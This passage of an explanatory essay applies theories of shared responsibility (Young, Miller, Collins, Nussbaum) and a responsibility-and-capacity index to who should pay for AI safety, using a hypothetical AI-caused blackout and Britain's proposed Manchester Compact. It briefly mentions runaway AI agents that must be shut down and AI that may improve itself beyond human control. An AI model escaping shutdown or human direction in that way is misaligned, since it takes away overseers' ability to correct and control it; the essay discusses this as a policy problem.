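Godoy worries that rich outsiders will decide what victims need without asking them. He cites a 1990s ban on child labour that left many children without an income and pushed some into sex work or more dangerous workplaces.

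*Why the Social Connection Model Fails* raises the more basic objection that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for a duty to change it. Suppose the best experts on shutting down runaway AI agents work at a university that has never built or used an advanced model. The university should surely help in an emergency, even one it had no part in causing. Participation is a good reason for a duty, but being able to help can also be a reason.

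### Miller's six connections

The political philosopher David Miller allows for several such reasons at once. In a passage that Thom Brooks quotes, Miller calls it "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when someone could remedy it, and concludes that somebody must be responsible for remedying it. He then looks for connections between the suffering and those who might relieve it. Dzah, in a thesis on Miller's theory, lists six such connections, and each applies to a different party in the blackout.

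| Connection | Why it singles out a party | Who it singles out |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Its conduct helped produce the harm | Alder, Birch and Dale |
| Outcome | The harm was a foreseeable result of its choices, even if it did nothing wrong | Alder and Dale, perhaps Birch |
| Moral | It was at fault | Alder and Dale |
| Benefit | It gained from what caused the harm | Flint and Alder's investor, Elm |
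| Capacity | It can put things right | Dale, both developers and the government |
| Community | It belongs to the same community as the victims | The government and fellow citizens |

Miller has no formula for combining these connections, so people must judge how strong each one is in the case at hand. On the first night of the blackout, capacity matters most, because people could die while Dale and Alder argue about fault. Fault matters much more in deciding who pays for the repairs.

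Brooks objects in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* that a country could cause another's suffering, be to blame for it, and still escape the duty to remedy it. This is less worrying if the party that acts first doesn't have to bear the final cost. The government can send generators tonight and bill Alder and Dale later. Brooks also points out a harder problem, which is that no international body ensures that the responsible countries help.

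*Distributing States' Duties* (Collins, 2016) roughly ranks the connections. Wrongdoers pay first, and parties with other connections, such as benefit or capacity, "top up" whatever is missing. If Alder and Dale could pay only $7 billion of a $10 billion repair bill, those who had profited or could best afford it would cover the other $3 billion. Before a disaster, when nobody may have done anything wrong yet, the top-up could be the whole bill.

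### Ten percent of the past, twenty percent of the capacity

Climate researchers have turned two of these connections into arithmetic. The UN climate convention asks countries to act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Baer, Kartha and colleagues (2009), in *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework*, define responsibility as a country's contribution to the problem and capacity as its ability to pay. A *responsibility-and-capacity index* combines the two:

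share of the effort = w × share of past contribution + (1 − w) × share of capacity

Here w is the weight on past contribution, between 0 and 1. With equal weights (w = 0.5), a country with 10 percent of past emissions and 20 percent of the world's capacity bears 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 percent of the effort. The table adds a second country with 30 percent of past emissions and 15 percent of capacity.

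| Weight on past contribution | First country | Second country | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 75% | 12.5% | 26.25% | 61.25% |
| 50% | 15% | 22.5% | 62.5% |
| 25% | 17.5% | 18.75% | 63.75% |
| 0% | 20% | 15% | 65% |

The shares add up to 100 percent whatever the weight. But if the effort costs $1 trillion, moving from the top row to the bottom doubles the first country's bill, from $100 billion to $200 billion, and halves the second's, from $300 billion to $150 billion. Each country will therefore probably find principled reasons to support the weight that lowers its bill.

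SEI's *The Climate Equity Reference Calculator* also lets users choose the weight, the year from which past emissions count, and how progressive the index is, meaning how much more heavily it counts the income of richer people. One way to make the index more progressive is to ignore income below a threshold. Suppose people in one country earn $10,000 a year and people in an equally populous one earn $50,000. The richer country has five times the income. With a threshold of $7,500, only $2,500 per person counts in the poorer country and $42,500 in the richer one, so the richer country has 17 times the capacity.

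According to *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities*, governments have never listed benchmarks in climate agreements for judging whether a country's effort is fair.

### Can a duty be ignored forever?

Some parties may not do their share, however the shares are weighted. Martha Nussbaum raised this problem for Iris Marion Young's account in the foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice*. If responsibility concerns only the future, a company that does nothing this year merely has a duty to act next year, which it can also ignore. Nussbaum argues that once the time for acting has passed, someone who failed to act is guilty of that failure.

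Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, add that ignoring past blame would be unfair and would reward delay. A country that wasted its money on its army would have less capacity left, so it could leave more of the cost to countries that had managed their money well. If nobody will be held responsible for inaction, there is little reason to act now.

Young argued that people who do too little deserve criticism but not blame, because blame makes people defensive and sets them against those they need to work with. Barry and Ferracioli reply that campaigners against sweatshops mobilized Nike's customers by blaming the company.

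Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, defends Young against the charge of inconsistency. A duty could exist only until the time for acting has passed, just as "Tomorrow is Sunday" is true on Saturday and false on Sunday. But Smyth doubts that people could live with this idea. Homeowners who learn that they contribute to Sandy's troubles will probably feel guilty however gently someone tells them, and in practice criticism works just like blame. The philosopher Robin Zheng replies to critics that Young's model also refers to the past, but Smyth answers that Young looked back only to understand how the process works.

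Nussbaum has the better argument, and accepting it would leave most of Young's account intact. Blaming a company for ignoring a duty it knew about is different from blaming it for taking part in the process. Sandy's landlord did nothing wrong by selling, but he would deserve blame if he then spent ten years obstructing every plan for cheaper housing. When the duty is to pay money, any unpaid amount should carry over. A developer that owes $100 million a year for safety work and pays nothing for three years should owe $400 million in the fourth, plus interest.

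### Who should pay for AI safety before a disaster?

AI developers score highly on all of Young's measures. They control the technology, profit from it, have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, and are few enough to organize. Held's argument about strangers on a train implies that they can be at fault for failing to organize.

An index could divide the cost of work that benefits everyone. Suppose the industry and its suppliers have to raise $10 billion a year. Alder has 20 percent of their combined capacity, and experts estimate that it contributed between 5 and 20 percent of the risk so far. If only contribution counts, Alder's bill could be from $500 million to $2 billion. If capacity and contribution count equally, it falls between $1.25 billion and $2 billion, so the bill depends much less on a figure that nobody can measure well. But a developer then saves less by becoming safer.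 A separate charge on the risk each developer adds would deal with that.

Who should do the work, and who should pay for it, depends partly on the work:

- **Safety research.** Developers must study their own unreleased models, because outsiders usually can't. Research that helps everyone should come out of the shared fund. Flint and Elm should pay into it because they profit from the race, even where they are not to blame for it. Iwaki (2021) uses Miller's theory in a similar way, for affluent people who contribute to and benefit from a harmful economic system.
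- **Evaluation.** Developers should pay for tests of their models, but they shouldn't choose the tester or be able to withhold the money after a bad result. A public body could collect the fees and appoint the evaluators.
- **Emergency response.** Dale needs engineers who can run the grid without AI, and Alder and Birch need staff who can shut down their agents at any hour. They should pay for these themselves. The government has to coordinate the response and look after the public, and it can recover the cost later from whoever was at fault.

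Governments also have a duty to make a rule that binds all the competitors, since no company can do so. Young blamed states for allowing sweatshops, though she accepted that some poor countries had little power to refuse investors. Rich countries that compete for AI companies have a much weaker excuse.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed an international agreement that would assign some of these duties. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI may be close to improving itself without human direction. He wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

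1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The second guardrail gives developers a clear duty, and the third gives independent experts a role. The first and fourth describe good outcomes without saying who must achieve them. This is a serious gap in the first, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that outcome. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s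 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and those standards could name who is responsible for each task.

The proposal also leaves open who pays. Britain is offering the institute's expertise to developers and to other countries. Its latest budget put £500 million towards testing advanced AI, defending against cyberattacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. British taxpayers are therefore paying for some tests of models whose profits go mostly to American companies. This is a sensible start, because testing shouldn't wait while the parties argue about their shares, and public money keeps the testers independent of the developers. But by Young's measures of power and privilege, the developers should eventually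 repay the public money.

Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the agreement needs the United States and China. Britain intends to seek it before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes sense for limiting the race, which a British law could hardly slow, but less sense for incident reporting. The government already plans to make essential services report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, and it could require something similar of any AI developer that sells in Britain. It could do this without an international agreement, so other countries' refusal would be a poor excuse for not having done it if the talks fail.
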